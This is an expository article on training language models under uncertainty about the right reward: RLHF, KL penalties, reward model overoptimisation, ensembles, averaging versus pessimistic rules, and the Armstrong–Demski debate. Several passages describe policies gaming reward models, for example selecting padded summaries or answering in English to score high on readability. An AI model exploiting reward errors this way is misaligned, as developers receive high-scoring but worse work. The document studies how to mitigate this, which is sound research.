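# Training an AI system on several candidate reward models when the right one is unknown

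## Why one might train on several rewards

Developers train many AI systems by reward. A program scores what the system does, and training adjusts the system to raise its scores. This works only if the score measures what the developers want, and often nobody is sure that it does. Developers may have several reward functions that each plausibly express what they want, with no decisive reason to choose one over the others. They can commit, which means picking one and optimising it as if it were known to be right, or they can hedge, which means choosing a system based on how it does across several candidate rewards. Most recent work on this choice concerns language models, so the terms below come from that work.

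### How a language model learns from comparisons

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces another, the response, by sampling from all possible responses according to their probabilities. Training changes the rule that assigns these probabilities. Researchers call this rule a policy and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x.

People can often tell a good response from a bad one without being able to write down a formula for the difference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to train a model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used it to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. They started with a model, the initial policy, that had already learned from example summaries. For each post, they sampled summaries from several sources, including the current and initial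 policies, and asked people to pick the best. They then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and used reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its summaries scored higher on the reward model. This cycle can repeat with fresh samples.

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) describes the construction: copy the weights of a pretrained model, replace the final layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on the comparisons. A formula due to Bradley and Terry links the numbers to the choices. If r(x, y) is the score of response y, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is

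P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

A gap of 0 between the scores means even odds, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance that people choose the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. Training adjusts the network to give high probability to the choices people made, by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. The formula uses only the gap, so adding 10 to every score for a given prompt doesn't change the predictions. The comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of a score.

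### What training does with the score

If training simply maximised the score, the policy would end up always giving whichever response the reward model happens to score highest, however odd. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy π₀, the model as it stood before reward optimisation. The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy concentrates on responses that the old one rarely gave. The full objective is

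maximise E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and β sets how heavy the charge is.

This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, write each reward r(y) as β · log exp(r(y)/β) and collect the terms. The objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

with

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum: the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Take two responses that were equally likely at the start, with scores one point apart. At β = 1 the better-scoring one ends up with probability 0.73, and at β = 0.25 with 0.98. A small β amounts to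 a great deal of trust in the score. A constant added to all the scores for one prompt cancels against Z and changes nothing.

Best-of-n selection is a cruder method that needs no further training of the policy. It samples n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. Raising n has much the same effect as lowering β. The KL divergence of the resulting policy from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

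### Overoptimisation

Both methods search for high scores, and a response can have a high score because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it. An invented example shows how the balance shifts. Suppose that 99 in every 100 summaries are ordinary ones, with true quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model scores all of these perfectly. The remaining one in 100 pads itself out with confident repetition. Its true quality is −2, but the reward model gives it 5. Best-of-n selection then has these average results:

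| n | Score on the reward model | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 1.54 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 2.89 | −0.43 |

The reward model in the example is right 99% of the time. At n = 4, selection mostly weeds out poor ordinary summaries. At n = 64, there is a 47% chance that the samples include at least one padded summary, in which case a padded summary is selected. The score rises throughout the table, while true quality peaks at around n = 5. Overoptimisation is the stage at which raising the reward score leaves true quality unchanged or lowers it.

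Overoptimisation is hard to measure on real systems because each measurement of true quality would need a human judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human with a fixed "gold" reward model, which supplies the comparisons and later grades the results. The proxy reward models that the policy optimises are trained only on those comparisons. The gold model is generally much larger than the proxies. Coste, Anwar and colleagues explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that this size gap imitates the inability of any finite network to fully capture human preferences. As the policy is optimised, the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy and then falls. Both the rise and the fall are slower per unit of KL divergence with reinforcement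 learning than with best-of-n, but the relation between proxy score and gold score is similar for the two methods. Larger proxies and more data reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much optimisation a given quantity of data can support. Its theoretical model treats the qualities of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy at KL divergence K from the reference policy can improve on it by at most σ√(2K) on average, however much is known about the responses' quality. The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which only some fraction p is relevant to a given prompt, so the average gain can't exceed the gain from picking the best of about 2pM draws, which is roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)). Once K passes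 roughly log(pM), this second limit is the lower one, and moving further from the reference policy brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

The independence assumption is strong, because a real reward model generalizes from one response to similar ones. Even so, Aouad and colleagues report that the square-root-of-logarithm form explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

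### Where several candidates come from

A set of candidate rewards r₁, …, rₖ can arise in at least three ways, and the literature doesn't always keep them apart.

The candidates may be noisy estimates of one target. Reward models trained for the same target will differ a little if they have different random starting points or use different samples of the comparisons. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) formalises this case by treating the candidates as independent draws from one distribution of approximations to a single perfect reward. Researchers also produce such candidates on purpose. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, each reward model gets its own random final layer and its own version of the data, in which each comparison is either counted twice or left out, with equal probability.

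The candidate reward models may represent competing specifications of what is valuable. A developer may wonder whether to reward a medical assistant for the patient's comfort or for the patient's understanding, or whether a good summary is a complete one or a short one. Even if each specification had a perfectly accurate reward model, the developer would still be unsure which to use. This is value uncertainty, which concerns which reward to pursue rather than any matter of fact.

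The reward models may also represent the preferences of different people. One reader likes long answers, another likes short ones, and the same policy has to serve both, even when there is no doubt about what each reader prefers.

Why the origin matters is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose two candidates score three responses to the same prompt as follows.

| Response | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
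|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 9 |

If the two candidate reward models come from training runs aimed at the same target, response A has one true quality, and the disagreement between its two scores means that at least one is off by 4 points or more. The average, 5, is a sensible estimate, and more comparisons should bring the scores together.

Candidate 1 might instead reward thoroughness and candidate 2 brevity. A is long, so its scores of 9 and 1 may both be accurate, and more data would only confirm them. The average is then no longer an estimate of a hidden quantity. It might reflect a decision to count thoroughness and brevity equally, but that is a value judgement that someone has to make.

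If the candidate reward models represent two readers, both scores are again correct, each for a different reader. The developer still has to decide how much each reader should count. Giving A to one reader and C to the other would avoid the conflict, an option that a developer undecided between two specifications doesn't have.

The table looks the same in all three situations, so a training procedure that uses only the scores cannot distinguish them. The situations also mix in practice, because readers may conflict and the estimate of what each one wants also contains errors. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) handles this by splitting a response's overall score into an estimated utility and a weight for each party, and by separately tracking how much the utilities and the weights vary when someone rewords the response without changing its meaning. Such variation is plainly noise in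 either part, unlike a stable difference between two parties' utilities.

Other work treats measurement noise and differences of taste alike. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) gives three causes of variation in reward scores: the small amount of preference data, the randomness of training, and, where people supply scores directly, the diversity of their opinions. In one set of experiments, a language model is asked to speak for a diverse population and give a range of likely judgements of a text's aesthetic value, on a scale from 1 to 100. The paper defines the true reward as the midpoint of that range. If half the population would rate a poem at 20 and the other half at 80, the true reward would be 50, a rating that nobody in the population gave. This is a fair way to handle measurement noise, but when tastes differ, the definition assumes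 an answer to the disputed question of what the true reward is.

### How far reward models disagree

Noise is the easiest of the three sources to measure, since one can train the same reward model repeatedly and compare the scores. Gopalan (2024) described doing this with ten models in the talk *Towards Reliable Alignment*. The ten models gave widely different scores to a short, correct answer to the question of who created Superman.

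Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, report the measurement on four parts of RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models. Each item has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. For each item, they computed the variance across the ten models of the accepted response's score and of the margin, which is that score minus the rejected response's score. Scores run from 1 to 20.

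| Test set | Variance of the score (mean) | Variance of the margin (mean) | Variance of the margin (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Most of the variance in the scores is harmless, even though a variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of a score, and shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change the optimal policy. What matters is the margin, the difference between two responses' scores. It hardly varies on the reasoning items, so nearly all of the 4.71 variance comes from differences in level. On the chat items, the margin has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so the reward models do differ on how much better one response is than the other. They may still rank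 the responses the same way, since a standard deviation of 1.5 would almost never reverse the order if the average margin on an item were 5 points.

Banerjee and colleagues built their ten reward models in a way that limited how much they could differ. They first trained one reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, using a two-billion-parameter language model as its base. They then added nine more output layers, froze everything beneath, and trained only the ten output layers, which together have 20,480 parameters. All ten models therefore use the same internal representation of a text and differ only in how they convert it into a number, whereas models trained separately from the start could differ much more.

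*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models built on language models from separate pretraining runs. Given the same 16 responses, two such models chose different ones as best more than half the time, on both tasks studied and at every model size. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed substantially more often. Disagreement also tended to grow as the policy was trained, because the policy became tuned to its particular reward model and drifted towards responses unlike those in the comparison data. A developer who uses only one reward model therefore relies on accidents of that model's training, and does so more as optimisation continues.

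### Hedging and its alternatives

Suppose that, in the earlier example with responses A, B and C, one of the two candidates is right and each is equally likely to be. A developer who commits to candidate 1 trains the policy towards A, which scores 9 if candidate 1 is right and 1 if it is wrong. A developer who hedges can train the policy towards B, which scores 6 either way. Hedging therefore scores 3 points lower if candidate 1 is right and 5 points higher if it is wrong.

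Picking a candidate at random is not a hedge, because the policy still commits to one candidate, even though the choice favours neither. The policy ends up giving A or C, so the expected result is 5 whichever candidate is right, and the actual result is 9 or 1. In this example, the hedge does better than picking at random even on average.

That advantage depends on B being available. If both candidates scored B at 4, the coin toss would have the better average, and the only reason to prefer B would be to avoid the worst outcome. A policy can also answer half of its prompts with A and the other half with C. This has the same expected result as the coin toss, but the outcome varies across conversations instead of being settled for the whole deployment by one draw. Hedging is therefore most useful when some responses do fairly well on every candidate, and how often such responses exist is an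 empirical question.

Developers can also put off the decision and gather more evidence, either by collecting more comparisons, mainly of responses on which the candidates disagree, or by having the system ask users what they want. Where the disagreement comes from noise, this addresses the cause, but the returns diminish quickly. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the supportable KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises it from about 7 to about 14, and the attainable gain in quality grows by only about 40%. Some doubt will remain at any realistic budget, so the developer still has to choose a policy without being sure which candidate is right.

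Collecting more comparisons may help very little when the candidates are rival specifications, because annotators have to apply some standard of their own, and it is uncertain which standard they should apply. If the candidates represent different people, better evidence allows a more exact description of the conflict between them but does not resolve it.

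## Averaging the candidates, and when an average fails to hedge

The simplest way to hedge is to average the candidate rewards, giving more weight to those more likely to be right. The argument for this comes from the general theory of choice under uncertainty and has four premises.

1. One of the candidates r₁, …, rₖ is the right reward.
2. The developer can give each candidate a credence wᵢ, the probability that it is the right one. The credences add up to one.
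3. The candidates share a scale. A point gained on candidate 1, if candidate 1 is right, is worth as much as a point gained on candidate 2, if candidate 2 is right.
4. When the outcome is uncertain, the best choice is the one with the highest expected value.

If all four hold, the developer should choose the policy that maximises

w₁ · E(r₁) + … + wₖ · E(rₖ)

where E is again the average over prompts and over the policy's responses. This is the expected-reward rule. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose the developer has credence 0.55 in candidate 1 and 0.45 in candidate 2. Response A then averages 0.55 · 9 + 0.45 · 1 = 5.4, B averages 6 and C averages 4.6. The rule selects B, and keeps selecting it until the credence in one of the candidates passes 0.625.

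### The average is itself a single reward

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the rule amounts to maximising E(w₁r₁ + … + wₖrₖ). A developer can compute the weighted sum for each response and use it as the reward in any ordinary training procedure. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to the weighted geometric mean of the policies that training on each candidate alone would produce, because the formula for the optimum exponentiates the reward, which turns a sum of scores into a product. If candidate 1 alone would make a response 100 times more likely and candidate 2 alone would make it 100 times less likely, the two effects cancel at equal credences.

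This is convenient, but the weighted sum can be the same whether a response does moderately well on both candidates or very well on one and terribly on the other. Suppose both candidates scored B at 5 instead of 6. A would then have the higher average, 5.4 against 5, and the policy would move to A even though A scores only 1 on candidate 2. The developer averaged the candidates to hedge, but the policy would favor the same response as if it had been trained on candidate 1 alone.

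### A robot in a corridor

Stuart Armstrong examines this behaviour in the blog post *When Goodharting is optimal*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide to a goal once someone optimises the measure. Overoptimising a reward model is an example of this.

In Armstrong's example, a robot lives in a corridor of three squares and can move one square or stay put each turn. Candidate 1 gives a point for every turn in the left square, and candidate 2 gives a point for every turn in the right square. The numbers here are invented. Let the credences be 0.55 and 0.45, let the robot have 100 turns, and ignore the time it spends walking. If it spends t turns on the left and the rest on the right, the weighted score is

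0.55t + 0.45(100 − t) = 45 + 0.1t

Every extra turn on the left adds 0.1, so the robot goes left and stays there. It scores zero on candidate 2, although the developer thinks candidate 2 is almost as likely to be right.

Armstrong defends this outcome by arguing that nobody could have objected to the rule in advance. Someone who is sure that candidate 2 is right, but thinks the two candidates are equally likely to receive the higher credence, would expect an average of 50 turns under the expected-reward rule, since they would get either all 100 or none. A robot that divided its time evenly would give that person slightly less than 50, because it would waste turns crossing the middle. If the outcome still feels wrong, the reason must be something the example leaves out, and Armstrong looks for it.

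One omission is diminishing returns. Suppose t turns in a square are worth √t instead of t. The robot now maximises 0.55√t + 0.45√(100 − t), and the best split satisfies t/(100 − t) = (0.55/0.45)², or about 60 turns on the left and 40 on the right. The robot divides its time in proportion to the squared credences, so even a candidate with a credence of only 0.25 would get a tenth of the turns. Armstrong uses much weaker, almost linear diminishing returns, together with a discount on later turns, but the optimal policy still goes back to both ends infinitely often, whatever the credences.

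The other omission is the possibility of compromise. If each turn in the middle square scores 0.7 on both candidates, with the original linear returns, the middle averages 0.7 per turn and the left end 0.55, so the robot stays in the middle. It gives up 0.3 on one candidate and gains 0.7 on the other, which Armstrong calls gains from trade between the reward functions.

Interactions can also be harmful when the best states on one candidate are bad on the other, even if the two scores add up to a high total. In a further variant, one state is worth 1.5 on one candidate and −0.1 on the other. At the credences used here, the state that favours candidate 1 averages 0.78, which beats even the middle square, so the robot chooses it and does worse on candidate 2 than if it had done nothing. Armstrong first described such cases as negative-sum, but corrected the post after a reader objected that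 1.5 and −0.1 add up to more than the two scores in Armstrong's own example of gains from trade.

| Version of the corridor | Optimal behaviour | Result on candidate 1 | Result on candidate 2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear returns | Stay left | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Square-root returns | 60% left, 40% right | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Middle square worth 0.7 to both | Stay in the middle | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
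| State worth 1.5 and −0.1 | Stay in that state | 1.5 | −0.1 | 0.78 |

(The results in the second row are fractions of what each candidate would give if the robot spent all its time at that candidate's end.)

### The Pareto boundary

We can explain these results with a graph in which each policy is a point, with its score on candidate 1 on the horizontal axis and its score on candidate 2 on the vertical axis. The Pareto boundary consists of the policies for which no alternative scores higher on one candidate without scoring lower on the other. Points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the credences. Maximising the average means sliding that line outwards as far as possible while it still touches an attainable point.

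With linear returns, the boundary of the corridor is the straight segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A line with a different slope can touch this segment only at an end, so the robot goes to one extreme unless its credence is exactly one half, and a tiny change around that value moves it from one end to the other. With square-root returns, the boundary is a quarter circle, and the point of contact shifts gradually as the credences change. With the valuable middle square, the boundary has a corner at (0.7, 0.7), and the point of contact stays there for any credence between 0.3 and 0.7. If the middle were worth only 0.4 to both candidates, its point would lie below the segment between the ends, and the robot would not choose it at any credence.

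How well an average hedges therefore depends on how far the boundary bulges outwards. A language model's expected score is linear in the probabilities it gives to its responses, so mixing two responses only reaches points on the straight line between them. Diminishing returns help the average hedge only if they are part of the score of a single response. If a developer wants a mix of thorough and brief answers because too many of either would be a waste, averaging scores one response at a time can't express that preference.

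The KL penalty provides a little hedging, because the optimal policy still gives some probability to responses whose average reward is slightly lower. That probability shrinks as the penalty's weight β falls, so there is less hedging when the developer optimises harder, which is also when errors in the reward do the most damage.

### Armstrong's conditions for trusting the average

Armstrong concludes that an average is reasonably safe under four conditions. One is that the developer uses the actual mixture, not just its most likely candidate. In the original corridor, both give the same result. But if a middle square is worth 0.7, committing to candidate 1 sends the robot left for an expected reward of 0.55 instead of the 0.7 it could have had from the middle square.

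The right reward also has to be among the candidates, and its credence can't be unfairly low. Armstrong thinks this condition is the hardest to satisfy. Proxies for what people want tend to be too simple, and learning methods tend to favour simple hypotheses, so a reward that captures everything people care about may start with too little credence because it is complicated.

The candidates need comparable scales, because otherwise training will favour whichever reward is easiest to increase. With many candidates, some will by chance be easy to optimise. Armstrong compares this to an auction, where the winner is usually the bidder who overestimated the prize's value.

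Finally, if what people want has diminishing returns, the candidate rewards have to reflect that. A reader pointed out that nobody knows exactly how fast the returns diminish, and that in a mixture of guesses, the ones that diminish most slowly will probably dominate. Armstrong answered that those should be rescaled too. Rescaling makes a large difference, so it matters how developers do it. Suppose the robot in the corridor gives equal credence to two rewards, one worth t points for t turns on the left and the other worth √t points for t turns on the right. Without rescaling, it spends a quarter of one turn on the right. If each reward is first divided by the most it could give in 100 turns, the robot spends 25 turns there.

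### Scores without a common unit

The third premise, a shared scale, is in doubt for reward models trained on comparisons. The unit of their scores is a convention, even though the Bradley–Terry formula ties every gap in scores to a probability. A more general formula divides the gap by a number s, which measures how noisy people's judgements are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader model by assuming, among other things, that s equals 1. Scores are therefore measured in units of the annotators' noise.

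Suppose 95% of annotators choose the more thorough of two typical responses when asked about thoroughness, but only 73% choose the briefer one when asked about brevity. The fitted reward gaps are then about 3 points for thoroughness and 1 point for brevity. A raw average gives thoroughness three times as much weight as brevity, only because people find thoroughness easier to judge.

Multiplying a candidate's scores by a constant has the same effect on the optimal policy as changing its credence. As a reader of Armstrong's post worked out, if candidate i's scores are Sᵢ times too large, its effective credence is wᵢSᵢ divided by the sum of these products over all candidates. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, and candidate 1's scores three times too large, the effective credences are 0.79 and 0.21. In the example with A, B and C, this is enough to make the rule choose A instead of B. The developer's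 stated credences remain the same, and nothing in the training run would reveal the problem.

More general distortions of the scores also do harm. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This holds for best-of-n selection with one model, but an average also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Squaring every score in the example preserves each candidate's ranking but raises A's average to 45 and B's only to 36.

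The undetermined offset for each prompt is as harmless in an average as in a single reward model, but it can change the result of rules that compare the candidates' scores with each other. For example, choosing the response with the highest minimum score selects B in the original table, but it selects C if candidate 2's scores all drop by 10, because every response then gets its lowest score from candidate 2. *Helping or Herding?* deals with this by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls the average of each pair towards zero. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as labels for toxicity, don't have this problem.

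### Normalising by range or by variance

Range normalisation rescales each candidate so that its worst result becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. Variance normalisation subtracts each candidate's mean and divides by its standard deviation over some set of responses. Both remove arbitrary units and offsets, but they can give the candidates different relative weights in the average.

Two candidates score the same 100 responses. Candidate 1 spreads its scores evenly between 0 and 1, while candidate 2 gives 1 to a single response and 0 to the rest. Both already have a range of 1, so range normalisation makes candidate 2's top response worth the whole distance from worst to best on candidate 1. The standard deviations are about 0.29 and 0.10, so variance normalisation makes it worth nearly three times as much. This difference isn't small, though Armstrong says that all the standard methods introduce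 "their own small distortions". Range normalisation has its own weakness with learned rewards because it relies on the most extreme scores, which are often errors.

Most experiments on normalisation combine objectives that developers want at once, but the arithmetic is the same for rival candidates. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) studies group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines which responses training makes more likely. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add the raw scores first. The paper proves that the correlation between each reward and the advantage then depends on that reward's spread. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations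 of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the first has very little effect on training. Normalising each reward separately before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

One experiment compared summing the raw rewards with normalising each reward separately before summing. The task was translating English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. In one example, a small Llama model trained on the raw sum scored 0.99 for readability by answering in simple English, which contains no difficult Japanese words. GPT-4o-mini judged accuracy and readability together over the whole Japanese test set. It preferred the raw-sum model's output to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model trained with separate normalisation. Two other base models also did better with separate normalisation, though the raw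 sum still improved on the untrained model in both cases.

*GDPO* (2026) also normalises each reward separately, but because normalising the sum can erase distinctions between responses. Suppose a group has two responses, and the second satisfies one of two yes-or-no rewards while the first satisfies neither. Normalising the sum gives advantages of −1 and 1. If the second response satisfies both rewards, the advantages are still −1 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger gap. Normalising each reward separately gives −2 and 2 when the second response satisfies both.

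But a candidate's variance may be informative. If all the sampled responses are harmless, the remaining differences in a harmlessness score are mostly noise, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes them as large as real differences in helpfulness. *DVAO* (2026) therefore gives more weight to rewards with higher variance in the group, on the grounds that they carry a stronger learning signal. But high variance doesn't always mean a stronger signal. In an experiment by Ichihara and colleagues with 50 possible actions, the three rewards were noisy readings of much the same underlying quality, and the one with by far the highest variance was almost pure noise. Training on the raw sum improved the other two slowly or not at all. Variance can come from noise, real differences between responses or just the choice of unit, and you can't tell which from the scores alone.

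### Adding probabilities instead of scores

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) avoid raw units by turning each score into a probability. For each prompt, they choose a reference response and call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference. Subtracting the reference's score removes the offset, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into the probability that the response is good. They then train on the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. If judgements on different properties are independent, this sum is the log-probability that the response is good on all of them.

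Their worked example compares two responses. The first, balanced response beats the reference 90% of the time on each property. The second beats it 99% of the time on one property and 45% on the other. Each response's raw scores add up to about 4.39 points, so training on the raw sum favours neither. The balanced response has a 0.81 probability of being good on both properties, compared with 0.45 for the second, and training on the transformed sum (at β = 1) favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

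The transformation also builds in diminishing returns. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, a reward model can hardly measure the difference, yet training on the raw score multiplies the second's probability relative to the first by ten. Training on the transformed score multiplies it by only 1.01. When Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, a separate evaluator model judged the results of the transformed sum better than those of the raw sum at every level of KL divergence. The raw sum usually did worse on one of the two properties.

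Developers want both helpfulness and harmlessness, though, whereas a developer with rival candidate reward models believes that only one is right. For that developer, the probability that a response is good is the average of the candidates' probabilities, weighted by credence. With equal credences, this average is 0.90 for the balanced response and 0.72 for the lopsided one, so the balanced response still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. This puts the candidates on a common scale only if beating the reference matters equally under each of them, which is again a value judgement.

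### Demski's objection

Rescaling can't help if the first premise is false and none of the candidates is right. Armstrong had earlier argued that an AI system could escape Goodhart's law by properly representing its uncertainty about what people want. Abram Demski doubts this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). An average of several roughly right rewards is itself a roughly right reward, so if such rewards become dangerous under heavy optimisation, it isn't clear why the average should be any safer. The average may be closer to the truth and so withstand more optimisation before it becomes dangerous, but Demski sees this as a difference of degree.

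Including the right reward in the average doesn't guarantee that the chosen response will score well on it, because a credence only sets the rate at which the rule trades one candidate's score against another's. Suppose ten candidates with scores from 0 to 1 have a credence of 0.1 each. A response that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth averages 0.9, so it beats a response that scores 0.85 on all ten. If the tenth candidate is the right one, the rule has chosen a worthless response over one that scores 0.85. Demski notes that only a weight above one half rules this out in general.

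This assumes that at least one of the hypotheses under consideration is true, which statisticians call realisability. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it. Evidence tends to move credence towards the truth when the assumption holds, but when it fails, credences may never stop swinging between wrong hypotheses as new evidence comes in. Demski thinks it will usually fail, because the world is far more complicated than any set of hypotheses that a system inside it can represent. There may not even be a single true utility function that describes what a person wants.

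Demski has more confidence in calibration, which means learning from experience when one's estimates are systematically too high. If options with an estimated value above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner will lower such estimates. This doesn't require the truth to be among the hypotheses, but it relies on experience, and heavy optimisation leads to options unlike any tried before.

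The later *AISC team report* (2023), from a project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, partly supports both sides. It gives examples in which a system knows exactly how its proxy for the true value can err. In one, the size of the typical error varies at random from action to action. Very high proxy values then mostly indicate large errors, so an agent with correct beliefs chooses an action with a moderate proxy value. Expected-value maximisation is optimal here, as Armstrong says. But a real system only has an estimate of the correct beliefs, so the expected value it maximises is itself a proxy. According to the report, adding beliefs about those beliefs would probably not help.

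### Armstrong's replies

Replying under Demski's post, Armstrong agreed that realisability is necessary but thought it could be achieved. He suggested defining what people want as the output of a procedure that constructs it from observations, and making the set of possible outputs so large that it must include the right one. Demski answered that we may have to manage without such a large set in practice, and that people don't quite have utility functions.

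Armstrong also replied that the point about one half only applies when the right reward is roughly linear in resources. If losing some key ingredient would be a catastrophe, the loss is a large negative term in the average, so the system will give up a lot to avoid it. The corridor example shows a milder form of this effect. With square-root returns, the first turn on the right is worth far more than the hundredth on the left. Demski accepted that some further assumption could limit the damage, but preferred to look for one based on the tendency of candidates learned from the same data to agree.

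In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong concedes part of the objection. If no candidate mentions a variable that people care about, no mixture of the candidates will protect it. A system that optimises only economic output and human survival has no reason to preserve happiness, and may sacrifice it for a small gain in output. When developers know the relevant variables, they can be imprecise about the weights, but not about what kind of variable each one is. If nothing else has value without a particular variable, that variable is not safe under a reward that trades it off like any other.

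The same post argues against abandoning averages for more cautious rules, such as maximising the minimum over the candidates. If the developer has good reason to expect the cautious rule to do better, they can add that reason to the mixture by asking how bad the feared outcome is and how much it would be worth giving up to avoid it. One reader's counterexample was a driver crossing a field mined by an enemy. The enemy chose the mines' positions with the driver's likely route in mind, so the driver can't treat them as random, and preparing for the worst case makes sense. Reward optimisation is a little like this, since it searches for responses whose scores are too high.

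### Asking first

Another reply to Demski, from a commenter, is that a system unsure which of several candidates is right should ask, instead of optimising their average straight away. In the corridor with linear returns, a robot that goes straight to the left has an expected score of 55, while one that first finds out which candidate is right can score 100, so it would be worth waiting up to 45 turns for the answer. The more the candidates disagree about a plan, the more valuable it is to ask about that plan, so the system would tend to carry out only plans that are acceptable under every plausible candidate. The commenter added that the right reward needn't be among the candidates, provided that any plan unacceptable under the right reward is also unacceptable under at least one candidate.

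Demski agreed that this describes moderately capable systems well, but thought it would stop being accurate under heavier optimisation. Asking has drawbacks and diminishing returns, and at some point the remaining candidates may differ only in ways that no available evidence can settle. The system then optimises their average. The remaining candidates mostly agree on familiar plans, because they all had to fit what people said about such plans. They differ far more on unfamiliar ones, so the plans with the highest averages are likely to be unfamiliar ones that do extremely well on most candidates and terribly on a few. The system may well have a candidate that correctly scores such a plan as a disaster, but the high scores from the other candidates outweigh it in the average.

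The reply also works only if the system can ask questions and then revise its credences. A language model trained on a fixed weighted sum of reward models doesn't do that during training, even when the reward models score a response very differently.

Demski called the case for maximising expected value unclear, without claiming that doing so is wrong, and mentioned an alternative that never sacrifices a candidate completely. It multiplies the candidates together, each raised to the power of its credence. In the corridor with linear returns, the robot would maximise t^0.55 · (100 − t)^0.45 and spend 55 turns on the left and 45 on the right. This method needs each candidate's zero to be meaningful. Adding 450 points to both candidates' totals would keep the robot on the left for all 100 turns, and a developer can't determine from comparisons between responses whether those 450 points belong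 there.

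## Penalising disagreement: minimum, variance and tail rules

If ten reward models all score one response at 1, and five of them score another at 6 while the other five score it at −4, both responses have an average score of 1. A developer who trusts the second response less needs a rule that lowers a response's value when the reward models disagree about it. Researchers call this approach pessimism. Usually the developer trains an ensemble of several reward models, combines their scores for each response into one number, and uses that number as the reward in ordinary training. The same rules can be applied to any set of candidate rewards, but the arguments for them depend on where the candidates came from.

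### The rules

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares the plain average with two pessimistic rules. The minimum, which the paper calls worst-case optimisation, gives a response the lowest of its scores r₁, …, rₖ. The variance rule, or uncertainty-weighted optimisation, gives it

μ − λσ²

where μ is the mean of the scores, σ² is their variance and λ is a number that the developer chooses. The minimum has nothing to tune.

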